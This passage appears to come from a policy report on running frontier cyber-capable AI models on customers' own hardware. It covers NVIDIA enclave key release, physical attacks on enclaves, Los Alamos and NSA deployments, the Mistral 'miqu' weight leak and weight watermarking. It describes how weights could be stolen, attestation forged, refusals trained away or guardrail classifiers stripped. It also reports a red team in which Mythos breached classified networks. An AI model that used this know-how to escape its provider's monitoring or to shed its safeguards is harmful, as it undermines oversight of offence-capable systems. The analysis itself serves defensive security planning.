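The reference data goes out of date. If NVIDIA or a processor maker finds that some of its chips are unsafe and revokes their certificates, the site will not find out until the next delivery. The key service also rejects expired data, so a site that missed its deliveries would eventually be unable to restart the model.

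A provider could write approvals that expire after 90 days. The power company would then need a new one every quarter, and a customer the provider no longer trusted would lose the model at its first restart after the deadline. That could take up to three months, or longer if the server did not restart. A power company might see the deadline as a danger, because a late approval could leave it without the model during an attack.

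### What is running and what is only announced

Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's cloud software on servers in a customer's building, has the best evidence of real use. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reports that Google made its Gemini models available there, generally for air-gapped sites and in preview for connected ones. Early adopters include three technology agencies of the Singaporean government and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI.

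In April 2026, Google Cloud announced a preview of its latest Gemini Flash models for connected sites with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and quoted a customer that runs Gemini locally to analyse its factory data. So at least one leading AI company is willing to put a closed model in other organisations' buildings. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* identifies enclaves and attestation as the means of protecting both weights and prompts at connected sites.

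The version on Dell's servers, which uses NVIDIA's confidential computing, has progressed more slowly. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) promised it for the second half of 2025. In May 2026, NVIDIA described it as "available in preview" with Gemini 3.0. Dell (2026) specified Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models, and said only that its AI solutions would arrive "throughout 2026".

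Customers can also rent this kind of system. TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026) describes a service that runs Gemini in data centres belonging to the cloud company Cirrascale, with an air-gapped option. Customers don't have to buy servers, but the service is "on-premises" only in a loose sense, because their code would still go to another company's building.

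Dell's partnership with SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is less advanced. In May, NVIDIA wrote that SpaceXAI "will also bring" its models to Dell's systems, and Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* promised customers a way to use them without paying for each token. NVIDIA now lists the partnership as a success story and uses the present tense to describe how weights are protected on Blackwell GPUs. But neither company names a customer in these announcements, so the partnership is best treated as announced but not yet shown to be running.

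Fortanix has gone somewhat further with smaller models. In October 2025, it announced a ready-made on-premises platform with NVIDIA (Fortanix, 2025). By April 2026, according to Jaiswal, a leading voice AI company was installing its models at customers' sites in this way. Jaiswal does not name the company, but NVIDIA's success stories include Deepgram, a voice AI company that works with Fortanix in regulated on-premises environments. These installations suggest that providers will rely on key release to protect commercially valuable weights. The theft of a speech model would cost its owner money, but attackers could also use a stolen offence-capable model to break into other companies.

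Dell counts more than 5,000 customers for its AI Factory, the range of hardware and software that includes these partnerships, but some may use it only for open-weight models or their own. Dell's survey also found that 88% of respondents run at least one AI workload on-premises. This is evidence of demand for local AI in general, and it comes from a company that sells the servers.

None of these partnerships has publicly offered a model with relaxed safeguards for security work, such as Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber. Dell comes closest by suggesting that software companies use the local Gemini for "vulnerability scanning on proprietary codebases", which is the defender's task, but it does not claim that the model can write working exploits. Dell's agreement with OpenAI connects the coding agent Codex to customers' data but does not promise them OpenAI's weights. Anthropic's 2025 white paper with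 Pattern Labs allowed for a customer-side computing service, but it only set out design principles.

### When the customer has the hardware

The greatest danger for the provider is that the customer, or an intruder in the customer's building, has physical access to the machine. NVIDIA's threat model covers an administrator who tries to read the enclave's memory or copy readable weights from a disk. It excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes). These exclusions matter more in the customer's building, where the customer can keep the server for years, than in a cloud company's guarded data centre.

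Academic researchers showed in 2025 that attackers with physical access to a server can defeat its enclave protections. *Battering RAM*, from a team including researchers at KU Leuven, defeated protections in two kinds of enclave, Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, on servers with an older type of memory. *WireTap*, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted a secret attestation key from an Intel SGX server. *TEE.fail*, by an overlapping group, extended the findings to servers with newer memory and to TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines.

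Someone with a stolen attestation key could make an ordinary server look like a genuine enclave, and a key-release service that accepted the server's signature might then release the key to the weights. *TEE.fail* also showed that this affects NVIDIA's GPU protection, which relies on the processor's enclave.

Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim their enclaves prevent physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA's design uses either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP for protection on the processor, so it has the same limit. An attacker would still need skill and undisturbed time with the machine, and newer hardware may resist better. But a provider cannot assume that a sealed server in a customer's building is as secure as one in its own.

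Locks, cameras and surprise inspections would help, and the AI company could require them in the contract. It could also run dedicated servers itself, even on the customer's premises, an arrangement NVIDIA calls Confidential Bare Metal. That would keep the customer's administrators further from the weights. However, NVIDIA notes that the operator's software and administrators must still be trusted, so the customer would have to trust the AI company's staff with more of the system that handles its code.

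### Which attackers such a site could withstand

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels that can be used to describe how well a site is protected. Each level is based on the kind of attacker that a system could probably stop. The attacker budgets are RAND's rough figures for a single operation.

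| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an opportunity | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

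A locked server room at a small firm would probably reach level 1 or 2. A large bank's data centre, with guards, background checks and a log of every visitor, might reach level 3 if the provider also inspected it. Insiders are the main difficulty. RAND considered a few disloyal employees in an organisation that wants to protect the weights. Here, the people who manage the building work for the customer, which may care less about the provider's secrets.

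An ordinary company seems unable to reach level 4 or 5, because a foreign intelligence service could bribe or place a technician, and a government could order a company on its territory to surrender the server. The *TEE.fail* equipment cost less than $1,000, so any attacker in the table could afford it. They would also need expertise and access to the machine, which a state has more ways to get.

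Installing encrypted weights on customers' machines follows RAND's advice to use confidential computing, but doing so at many sites goes against its advice to keep weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Suppose a provider installed the same model at 200 organisations, roughly the size of Project Glasswing in June, and each had an independent 1% chance per year of having the weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft within a year would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

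The 1% is an illustration, but one theft would expose the model, however well the other 199 sites protected it. The provider would therefore have a strong reason to choose only a few customers with excellent physical security. It might also refuse sites abroad, where export law could apply to the copy as well.

### Encryption does not prevent misuse

A customer that cannot copy the weights can still use the model to attack somebody. Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict use of their permissive models when they cannot see what customers are doing. A private server is the extreme case of this, because the provider receives no prompts or answers, and that may be why neither company's cyber models appear in these partnerships.

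Some protection would remain. The model's trained refusals should be harder to remove than those of a readable copy, because the customer cannot read the weights and so cannot retrain them. The provider could also add a classifier to the virtual machine's image to block dangerous requests. If the customer removed the classifier, the attestation would change and the key service would not unlock the model. NVIDIA's design does not cover such guardrails, so the provider would have to supply and test them itself.

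Reporting misuse is harder than blocking it. The provider decides which events its software can report, but the customer controls whether to collect those reports and send any of them off-site. A contract could require the bank to pass on alerts that contain only a category and severity, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does for hosted models. The provider could also refuse to renew the key until it received them. On an air-gapped site, somebody would have to carry the alerts out, so an alert about an attack in progress might arrive weeks late.

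Usage limits would make a local model harder to sell. Dell advertised the local Gemini with one licence per server and use "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". A bank would welcome those terms, because a long scan would cost no more than a short one. With an offence-capable model, however, the lack of tracking would hide a sudden jump in usage that might reveal a stolen login. A counter inside the enclave could enforce a limit without recording any code, but a limit high enough for a bank's scans might also be high enough for an attacker.

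Unlimited private use would also help a customer train an imitation of the model, even if the original weights never left the enclave. A server producing 5,000 tokens per second across all its requests could generate a billion tokens in a little over two days. With hosted access, the provider might notice the traffic and close the account. On the customer's own machines, the provider would have to rely on the contract, the counter or an honest employee to detect or prevent the copying.

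As with any local copy, old safeguards could stay in use for a while, but the provider would have some power to replace them. Under NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, the provider can approve a new version and retire the old key, which would force an update at the next restart. Until then, someone inside the bank could keep exploiting a known jailbreak without the provider seeing the attempts.

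The bank itself would see much more, because its agent software runs outside the enclave, on machines it controls, and can record every prompt, file access and command. To prevent misuse, the bank can monitor all this without showing any of it to the provider. In a small firm, the user and the reviewer might again be the same person.

### What it would cost a bank and a small firm

NVIDIA's tested setup with Fortanix is a Dell server with eight GPUs and about 816 gigabytes (760 gibibytes) of GPU memory. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 1,000 gigabytes, so it would not fit. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 500 gigabytes and leave some room for the code it was reading. The design also supports GPUs with more memory, at a higher price.

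One protected mode on NVIDIA's older Hopper GPUs allowed only a single GPU per virtual machine, which has far too little memory for a frontier model. NVIDIA handled eight-GPU systems in a separate mode. Its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system protects 72 GPUs and the links between them as one unit, which could hold a very large model but would probably cost millions of dollars. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed with confidential computing, so the slowdown should matter less than the price.

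For a rough comparison, suppose a suitable eight-GPU server costs $400,000 and lasts four years, or $100,000 a year. Power and space might add $25,000 a year, and two engineers $400,000. The total is $525,000 a year, excluding the model's licence and a spare server. If a hosted scan of the bank's 5 million lines costs $64,000, as estimated earlier, the local server is cheaper only if the bank runs more than about eight scans a year.

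A large bank might well exceed that, because it probably has far more than 5 million lines of code and changes some of them every day. The 10,000 agent conversations in the earlier example come to 800 million tokens. At 5,000 tokens per second, the server would process these in about two days, provided it kept earlier text in its cache. The cache would be less of a worry than on a hosted server, because the code would stay in the bank's building.

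The bank would need several kinds of skill. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* divides the work among the model provider, the key-release authority, the confidential-computing supplier, the company that operates the servers and its security team. A bank already employs people who manage firmware, networks and encryption keys, but few of them will have run a GPU enclave. They might also have to build part of the system from source, because the standard packages for one common version of Linux lack some of the necessary patches.

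Google's managed service would reduce this work and the customer's need for specialists, because Dell installs the hardware and Google deploys and updates the software. But the bank would have less control over what changed and when, and Google's staff or software would need access to its machines. An air-gapped power station would therefore need rules about visitors and removable drives as well as a support contract.

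On the same assumptions, a small software firm that scanned its code twice a year would pay more than $260,000 per scan, excluding the licence. It could use a cheaper server for a smaller model, but it would still need somebody to maintain the enclave and handle failed attestations. Brad Maltz argued in *GPUs alone won't carry enterprise AI pilots into production* (Knight, 2026) that rising token bills and concern about where data is stored are pushing companies towards open-weight models. A small firm would have another reason to choose an open-weight model, since it needs no key service and no provider's permission to restart.

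## Weights placed in a guarded government site: OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

A provider may also let a customer hold its weights because it trusts the customer's guards, staff and secrecy rules. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it installed its o3 model at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons design center in New Mexico. Because o3 is much weaker than the cyber models of 2026, the case is better evidence about how a leading AI company will hand over its weights than about scanning code for flaws.

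### How the model reached the laboratory

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced their agreement on 30 January 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says the company would work with Microsoft to run o1 or a similar reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it. All three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would move Venado to a classified network.

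In May, an OpenAI representative brought the weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet.

Researchers first used the model for many kinds of science. According to Vox, it moved to the classified network in August, and on 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory confirmed that o3 was running there. The laboratory planned to use Venado for work such as studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. OpenAI had also listed cybersecurity and protecting the power grid among the expected uses, but the laboratory didn't mention searching software for vulnerabilities in its August statement.

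Users type questions at their desktop computers, much as they would with ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start. The move to the classified network cut off several scientific projects, which is one reason the laboratory wants two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, according to NNSA (2026). Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Mission Newsletter* (2026) explains that Mission is meant to run "frontier-scale AI models" alongside weapons simulations.

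It is unclear whether Venado still runs o3, which is now more than eighteen months old. OpenAI's December post *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) refers only to "advanced reasoning models". A newer model would presumably need another delivery by hand, so a site like this may fall behind hosted customers, who get each new version soon after its release.

### Guards instead of enclaves

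Employees of Triad National Security, the private contractor that manages Los Alamos for the NNSA, look after OpenAI's weights there. They need security clearances, which the government grants after a background investigation, to work with the classified systems.

To steal the weights, an outsider would have to get past the site's guards and into a secure building, or recruit someone who already works there. An employee who walked out with them could face prosecution for mishandling government secrets as well as for stealing a company's property, because security staff normally treat a drive as classified once someone has connected it to a classified system, whatever is on it. The laboratory has kept secrets since the 1940s. Vox's reporter saw a store of nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it on physical media and off any accessible network.

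The laboratory's protections work best against physical attacks on the machine, which enclaves resist least well. Los Alamos makes it very hard for a stranger to get time alone with Venado, but some administrators can probably read the weights. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory mentions enclaves or encrypted weights in its announcements. NVIDIA's published design for encrypted weights relies on Intel or AMD processors, but Venado's are Arm-based, so the laboratory would have had to change the design to use it.

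Insiders are therefore the main danger. Even the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples would fit on a portable drive, so an insider could carry the weights out in a briefcase, just as they were brought in. Clearances reduce this risk but do not remove it. Edward Snowden had one in 2013, when he took a large number of secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA) while working for a contractor. A site like Los Alamos should still withstand much stronger attackers on RAND's scale than a bank would.

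A provider could ask for both hardware protection and guards, so that an insider would have to defeat both. The provider would then also control the key. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI can switch off the model on Venado. In a dispute with the laboratory, OpenAI would have to rely on its contract and the laboratory's cooperation.

### Government clouds

Most classified use of commercial models probably happens on government clouds, where a technology company keeps the machines. In 2024, Microsoft put GPT-4 on a cloud for American intelligence agencies and cut that cloud off from the internet. Microsoft's cleared staff run the cloud, so OpenAI's weights stay with a company that already hosts its models, but the agencies have to trust those staff with their data.

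Anthropic reached classified networks through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and built Claude into its customers' work. Here the provider, the software supplier and the agency were three separate organisations, and Anthropic had less direct contact with users than with its ordinary business customers.

The arrangement broke down in 2026 because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the two sides went to court. By September, about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael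 said it had been a mistake to depend on one model, whoever made it. The change took more than six months even with the Pentagon's resources, so a private security team that builds its work around one provider's model should expect a slow and expensive move if the two fall out.

Secure access can also be too limited for scanning code. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, has no API and doesn't let users build agents. With a paid Claude account at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. A security team needs agents to scan code, so it would have the same trouble with a model it could use only through a chat window.

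### What is known about Mythos at the NSA

The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks, is the best-documented case of an intelligence agency using an offence-capable model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two sources, that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios could not establish how the agency was using the model.

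In June, Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, told a committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official confirmed part of the story to the Associated Press (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relays a different account from an editor at The Economist, who said Warner had misunderstood and that a red team was testing the security of internal networks. The two accounts are compatible if the model found serious flaws in an authorised test and Warner exaggerated how far it got.

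Neither account shows where the weights were. A red team can test a classified system with a model that runs elsewhere if it is allowed to send the necessary information out. The clearest sign that Mythos might run inside a classified network is a New York Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. Intelligence agencies reportedly lacked enough of NVIDIA's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos could run on older ones. Anthropic and the NSA were still completing the contract then, so this is evidence only of a planned installation.

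After the June export order, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, and its red teams reportedly had to stop because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. Defense One's sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older agreements. Some analysts heard that they would lose access only on 19 June, a week after Anthropic had switched the model off for its customers, so they may have had a separate arrangement. If the NSA had held its own copy, as Los Alamos does, Anthropic could not have switched it off remotely, although the agency's lawyers might still have told staff to stop.

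### Who can check how a government uses the model

Inspectors general at the Energy Department and the Pentagon can inspect classified sites, and members of the congressional intelligence committees can question officials in secret. In the Mythos episode, this kind of oversight let Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learn of the tests from the NSA's director, but the public still cannot tell whose description of the tests is right.

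The public also has difficulty finding out what the companies have agreed to. The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get heavily redacted papers from OpenAI's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million over two years. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that one clause called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the clause came from an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract left it out. A government lawyer confirmed to Biddle that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Biddle had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. OpenAI's denial is specific and could well be true, but outsiders cannot confirm it without seeing the final text.

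The wording of such a clause is especially important for an offence-capable model on an isolated network. If the provider receives no prompts, its only remaining safeguard may be the refusals trained into the model. If a customer negotiates their removal, only the customer's own rules limit which targets it can use the model against.

### What the provider gives up, and how the companies answer

The provider cannot monitor for misuse at an isolated classified site or on any other air-gapped network. It also doesn't see new jailbreaks used there, which it could have blocked for its other customers. Even full access to the prompts might not help much at an agency that plans attacks on foreign networks, because misuse classifiers would flag most of the agency's legitimate work and only the agency knows which targets it has authorised.

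OpenAI's answer in 2025 was human review. For the laboratories' nuclear security programme, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with clearances. Reviewing use cases is a reasonable check on new research projects, because scientists can describe them in advance. It would catch much less at a site where hundreds of people send the model requests every day, unless the reviewers could also read the logs.

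Anthropic has relied more on written limits and on having staff present. The draft NSA contract barred the model from processing Americans' data. Curry (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that Anthropic engineers were also working with NSA officials to build applications and teaching the officials to use Mythos for cyber operations. Those engineers would know about the applications they had helped build but might not hear of others. On a classified network, Anthropic would have trouble finding out whether the agency had broken the clause about Americans' data, and more trouble proving it in public.

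The Pentagon objects to such limits because it thinks the law should decide how the military uses its software. Some defence officials also told Axios that Anthropic's position showed it might not be there when the military needed it, which Anthropic denies. There is a good case for relying on the law, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But courts, voters and most members of Congress cannot enforce the law against conduct they never hear about. Contract limits have the same weakness, although a company with cleared staff on site has some chance of noticing a breach.

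### Which private defenders could offer something similar

Defence contractors are the most obvious candidates. Many already have guarded rooms, isolated networks and cleared employees, because classified work requires them. In the United States, a company can get clearance for such work only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it, usually because a contract requires access to classified information.

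Some large utilities come close to matching these protections. Federal rules require American nuclear power plants to have armed guards and to run background checks on anyone who enters sensitive areas without an escort. A few of the biggest banks have well-guarded data centres, and some of their security staff hold clearances so that government officials can brief them on threats. But weights kept at a bank would not normally be classified, so a thief would face the ordinary laws on theft, hacking and trade secrets, without the additional penalties for taking government secrets.

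A company that doesn't already employ guards would need about five to staff one post day and night. The post must be covered 168 hours a week, and the estimate allows for holidays and sickness. At $80,000 each, the guards would cost $400,000 a year. Adding the $525,000 estimated earlier for a local server and its engineers brings the total to $925,000. Hosted access costs $64,000 per scan, so the company would need to run more than 14 scans a year before the local setup became cheaper. A large bank with an existing guarded site could avoid most of the extra cost.

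Hospitals, small software firms and volunteer open-source maintainers could not realistically meet these conditions. Many foreign companies would also struggle, however good their security, because US security clearances are mostly limited to citizens and export law could apply to the weights.

Several smaller defenders could share one guarded site, as the three nuclear laboratories share Venado. A group of power companies might pay a cleared contractor to run the model and bring their code there on encrypted drives. The provider would have one copy to protect instead of one at each company, and could inspect the site regularly. But each company would have to let its code leave the building, and a single break-in could expose all their unpatched flaws.

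Even a company with excellent security might not persuade a provider to place model weights on its site. OpenAI described supporting the laboratories' nuclear work as part of its commitment to national security, and a bank that wants to scan its payment system cannot offer a comparable reason to take the risk.

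## Licensed copies and watermarked weights: the Mistral leak of 2024

Some AI companies license their weights to ordinary businesses to run themselves, without requiring armed guards or enclaves. A security team with a licensed copy could scan confidential code without sending any of it to the provider, but the provider would have to rely on the contract to stop the weights from spreading. In January 2024, a copy that the French company Mistral AI had given to an early customer appeared online.

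### How "miqu" got out

Around 28 January, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An anonymous user posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

People who tried the model soon suspected that it came from Mistral. It used the same prompt format as the company's other models, and Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan, wondered publicly whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. At half a byte per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. The model was also unusually good for one that anyone could download. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak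 from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it equalled or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open-weight model, in most early tests.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed in a post on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. Mistral had trained that model from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak Miqu 70B and Mistral 70B* (2024) reproduces the post.

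Mensch did not name the customer or explain how Mistral had identified it. Mistral may have traced the leak through the watermark, but it had few early customers to check, and someone may have admitted to the leak. The leak is therefore good evidence that Mistral was already marking its copies, but weak evidence that the marks can identify the source of a leak.

Mensch commented that the poster "might consider attribution" but did not demand that the poster take the files down. Removing them would probably have achieved little, because someone had already converted them into a form that is easier to retrain. Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF* page describes a version that another user trained further and posted. axra's *miqu-120b* has no documentation, but its name suggests that it also derives from the leaked files.

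Mistral could be relaxed about the leak of an old model that, by Mensch's account, it had distributed "quite openly", but the provider of an offence-capable model could not be relaxed about a leak. A similar leak had happened in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers and the weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*).

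### What a customer signs

The Canadian company Cohere also licenses models for customers to run themselves. Cohere's *Private Deployment* explains that a customer receives a licence key and a list of containers (software packages), and uses the key to download them. This key's stated purpose is to authenticate the download, whereas the key in NVIDIA's design unlocks encrypted weights each time the server starts. In an on-premises installation, the customer buys the GPUs and fully controls both its data and the AI system, according to Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*.

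Both companies publish terms for customers who buy through a partner and run the models on their own machines. The table below compares Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) with Cohere's *Client License Agreement* (last updated July 2026).

| | Mistral | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Once a year, on 30 business days' notice, with access to premises and computer systems | On 10 days' notice, during business hours |
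| Where the model may run | The customer's or cloud partner's machines | Machines the customer owns or controls, with no use from seven listed countries, including China and Russia |
| Security | The customer must protect the weights like its own secrets and report any leak immediately | The customer alone is responsible for securing its machines |
| When the licence ends | The customer destroys all copies within 7 days and certifies that it has done so | The customer deletes the model within 5 days and certifies this if asked |
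| Watermarks | In every model whose weights the customer can access | No mention, but Cohere may add measures to detect or prevent unauthorised use |

An audit could expose the code that the customer bought a local model to protect. An auditor looking for extra copies of the weights may need access to servers that also hold the bank's source code and list of unpatched flaws. Under the partner terms, Mistral has to use an outside auditor bound by professional confidentiality. Its separate terms for customers' own infrastructure let it send its own staff on only 10 business days' notice (Mistral AI, 2026). A bank would want to agree in advance which machines the auditor may examine, and perhaps keep the model on servers that store nothing else.

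Yearly audits are better at detecting unlicensed copies on a customer's servers than theft of the weights. If an employee copied the weights to a memory stick, an auditor arriving months later would probably find no extra copy on the bank's servers. The bank's access logs might show the copying, but someone would have to check them.

A security team would also worry about a clause in Cohere's agreement that gives the company the right to access, store and use what the customer enters into the model, for purposes that include checking compliance. Cohere's usage reports do not require confidential information, and Cohere could not practically collect the text from an air-gapped network. But a bank's lawyers would probably still want the clause removed.

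In these terms, neither company sets a fixed penalty for a leak. Mistral normally limits its liability to a customer to twelve months' fees, but neither side's liability is limited if it breaks the licence or the confidentiality rules. A customer that leaked the weights could therefore owe whatever loss Mistral could prove. This should make a large bank careful, but it is less of a safeguard with a small software firm, which might go bankrupt long before paying for the damage.

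An earlier contract, Mistral AI's *Terms of service* for cloud customers, was stricter about who could access the weights and where. It limited access to listed employees, each with a unique login, and banned taking the weights out of the cloud company's systems. The customer had to report even a suspected incident or near miss within 24 hours. None of these public terms ties a copy to a particular building, although a private order form could.

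Contracts also have to replace technical safeguards. Cohere forbids customers to modify its models, and Mistral forbids them to bypass its security or moderation mechanisms. But a customer with readable weights could train away the model's refusals, and the provider would be unlikely to find out. Mistral promises not to access customers' data unless they include it in a support request, and it asks some customers for reports of figures such as the number of users and pages. Mistral would not learn from these reports that an employee was using the model to attack another company.

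Many businesses nevertheless buy models in this way. *Cohere Private Deployments Shift Capex*, by the investment-research firm Sacra, estimates that private deployments bring in about 85% of Cohere's revenue and names Oracle, Fujitsu, LG and the Canadian bank RBC as customers. The estimate is secondhand and covers general business use, so it doesn't establish that any of these customers scans code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have not publicly offered their specialised cyber models on such terms.

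### Two ways to mark a model

Mistral is a public example of a vendor that ships watermarked weights to customers. In its current terms, it says only that the marks make each model traceable. In earlier terms, it said that the marks let it tell each customer's copy apart and that it kept a protected record of the marks. Mistral does not specify what kind of watermark it uses.

One kind is a pattern in the numbers themselves. For a simple version, a provider could choose a million weights and secretly draw a random pattern of +1s and −1s for each customer. Before delivering a copy, it would raise or lower each chosen weight by a tiny amount, ε, following that customer's pattern. If a suspect copy appeared later, the provider would subtract the original weights and calculate a score for every customer:

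score = (p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ) / (nε),

where *d* is the change in each weight, *p* is the customer's pattern and *n* is the number of chosen weights. The customer who received that copy scores 1, because every change matches the pattern. For anyone else, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving a typical score of about 1/√n, or 0.001.

Such a mark can survive later training because training is unlikely to change the weights in line with the secret pattern. Even if those changes were ten times as large as the mark, they would typically move the score by only about 0.01. Practical schemes must be more elaborate, since someone can rearrange a model's weights without changing what it does. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) gives each user a unique key and derives the mark from invariants, quantities that stay the same under such rearrangements.

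To check a suspect model this way, the owner needs a readable copy of that model's weights, a record of the marks and usually the original model. Getting the weights would have been easy with miqu, which anyone could download. If a thief offered the model only through a website, the owner would have to get the weights through a court or buy a copy from whoever was distributing it.

The other kind of watermark uses secret prompts. The provider trains the model to give chosen answers to questions that ordinary users would almost never ask. To check a suspected copy, the provider needs only the list of prompts and answers and a way to send questions to the model. It can train each customer's copy on different prompts, or on the same prompts with different answers, so that the answers identify whose copy leaked.

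A thief who runs the model controls its inputs and outputs, and could try to block strange prompts or alter the answers. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) therefore uses natural-looking prompts and combines the evidence from many of them, so the owner can recover the signature even if some answers are missing or changed.

Owners can sometimes recognise a copied model that carries no mark. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that tells related models from unrelated ones by comparing how they transform a text from one layer to the next. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes another method that works out a model's family tree from the words it produces, treating them like gene variants. These methods might have linked miqu to Llama 2, but they could not have identified the customer, because every customer's copy would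 share the same ancestry.

### How strong the evidence is

Say an investigator puts ten secret prompts to a suspect model and gets the chosen answer to five of them. An unmarked model might give the chosen answer to any one of these prompts 1% of the time. If the ten results are independent, the chance that an unmarked model produces at least five matches is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10,

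where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* prompts out of ten. This comes to about 2.4 in 100 million. Almost all of it is the chance of exactly five matches, 252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵.

The independence assumption may be badly wrong. Suppose one unmarked model in a hundred has a quirk that makes it give the chosen answer to all ten prompts, perhaps because the prompts look alike, and the other ninety-nine never give it. Each prompt would still produce a match in 1% of unmarked models, but the chance of at least five matches would also be 1%, more than 400,000 times the chance calculated by assuming independence.

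The provider can reduce this problem when it designs the mark, for example by drawing the answer to each prompt independently and at random from a hundred plausible ones. An unrelated model would then be unlikely to match the secret answers, however similar its own ten answers were to each other. Before relying on the prompts, the provider should also test them on many unmarked models.

Even if the calculation is sound, a match is weaker evidence when the owner has searched widely. Checking 1,000 suspect models against the marks of 200 customers involves 200,000 comparisons. At 2.4 in 100 million each, the chance of at least one false match is about 0.5%, which is small but far higher than for a single comparison. A court would also want to know that the owner chose the prompts before the leak, since anyone can find a few odd answers in a model afterwards and call them a watermark. The owner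 could show this by publishing a hash of its secret list before delivering any copies. *iSeal* (2025) addresses the related risk of someone falsely claiming a model by guessing its mark, and tests its own scheme against guessed keys.

A provider also needs spare prompts, because once it reveals the secret ones to prove its case, a thief can block them. Researchers have put 24,576 secret prompts and answers into a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters without making it less useful, and found that the marks remained after ordinary further training. At ten prompts per customer, that would be enough for more than 2,400 customers, or fewer if the provider kept spares.

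A watermark match shows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. The bank might have a dishonest employee, or an intruder might have taken the file from its servers. The bank could also argue that the leak came from the provider. In its earlier terms, Mistral anticipated this argument and promised to destroy its own version of each customer's marked model after delivery, leaving the customer as the "sole holder". If a leak occurred, Mistral would pay an independent expert to trace the copy. If the expert traced it to the customer, Mistral could end the contract at once and seek compensation.

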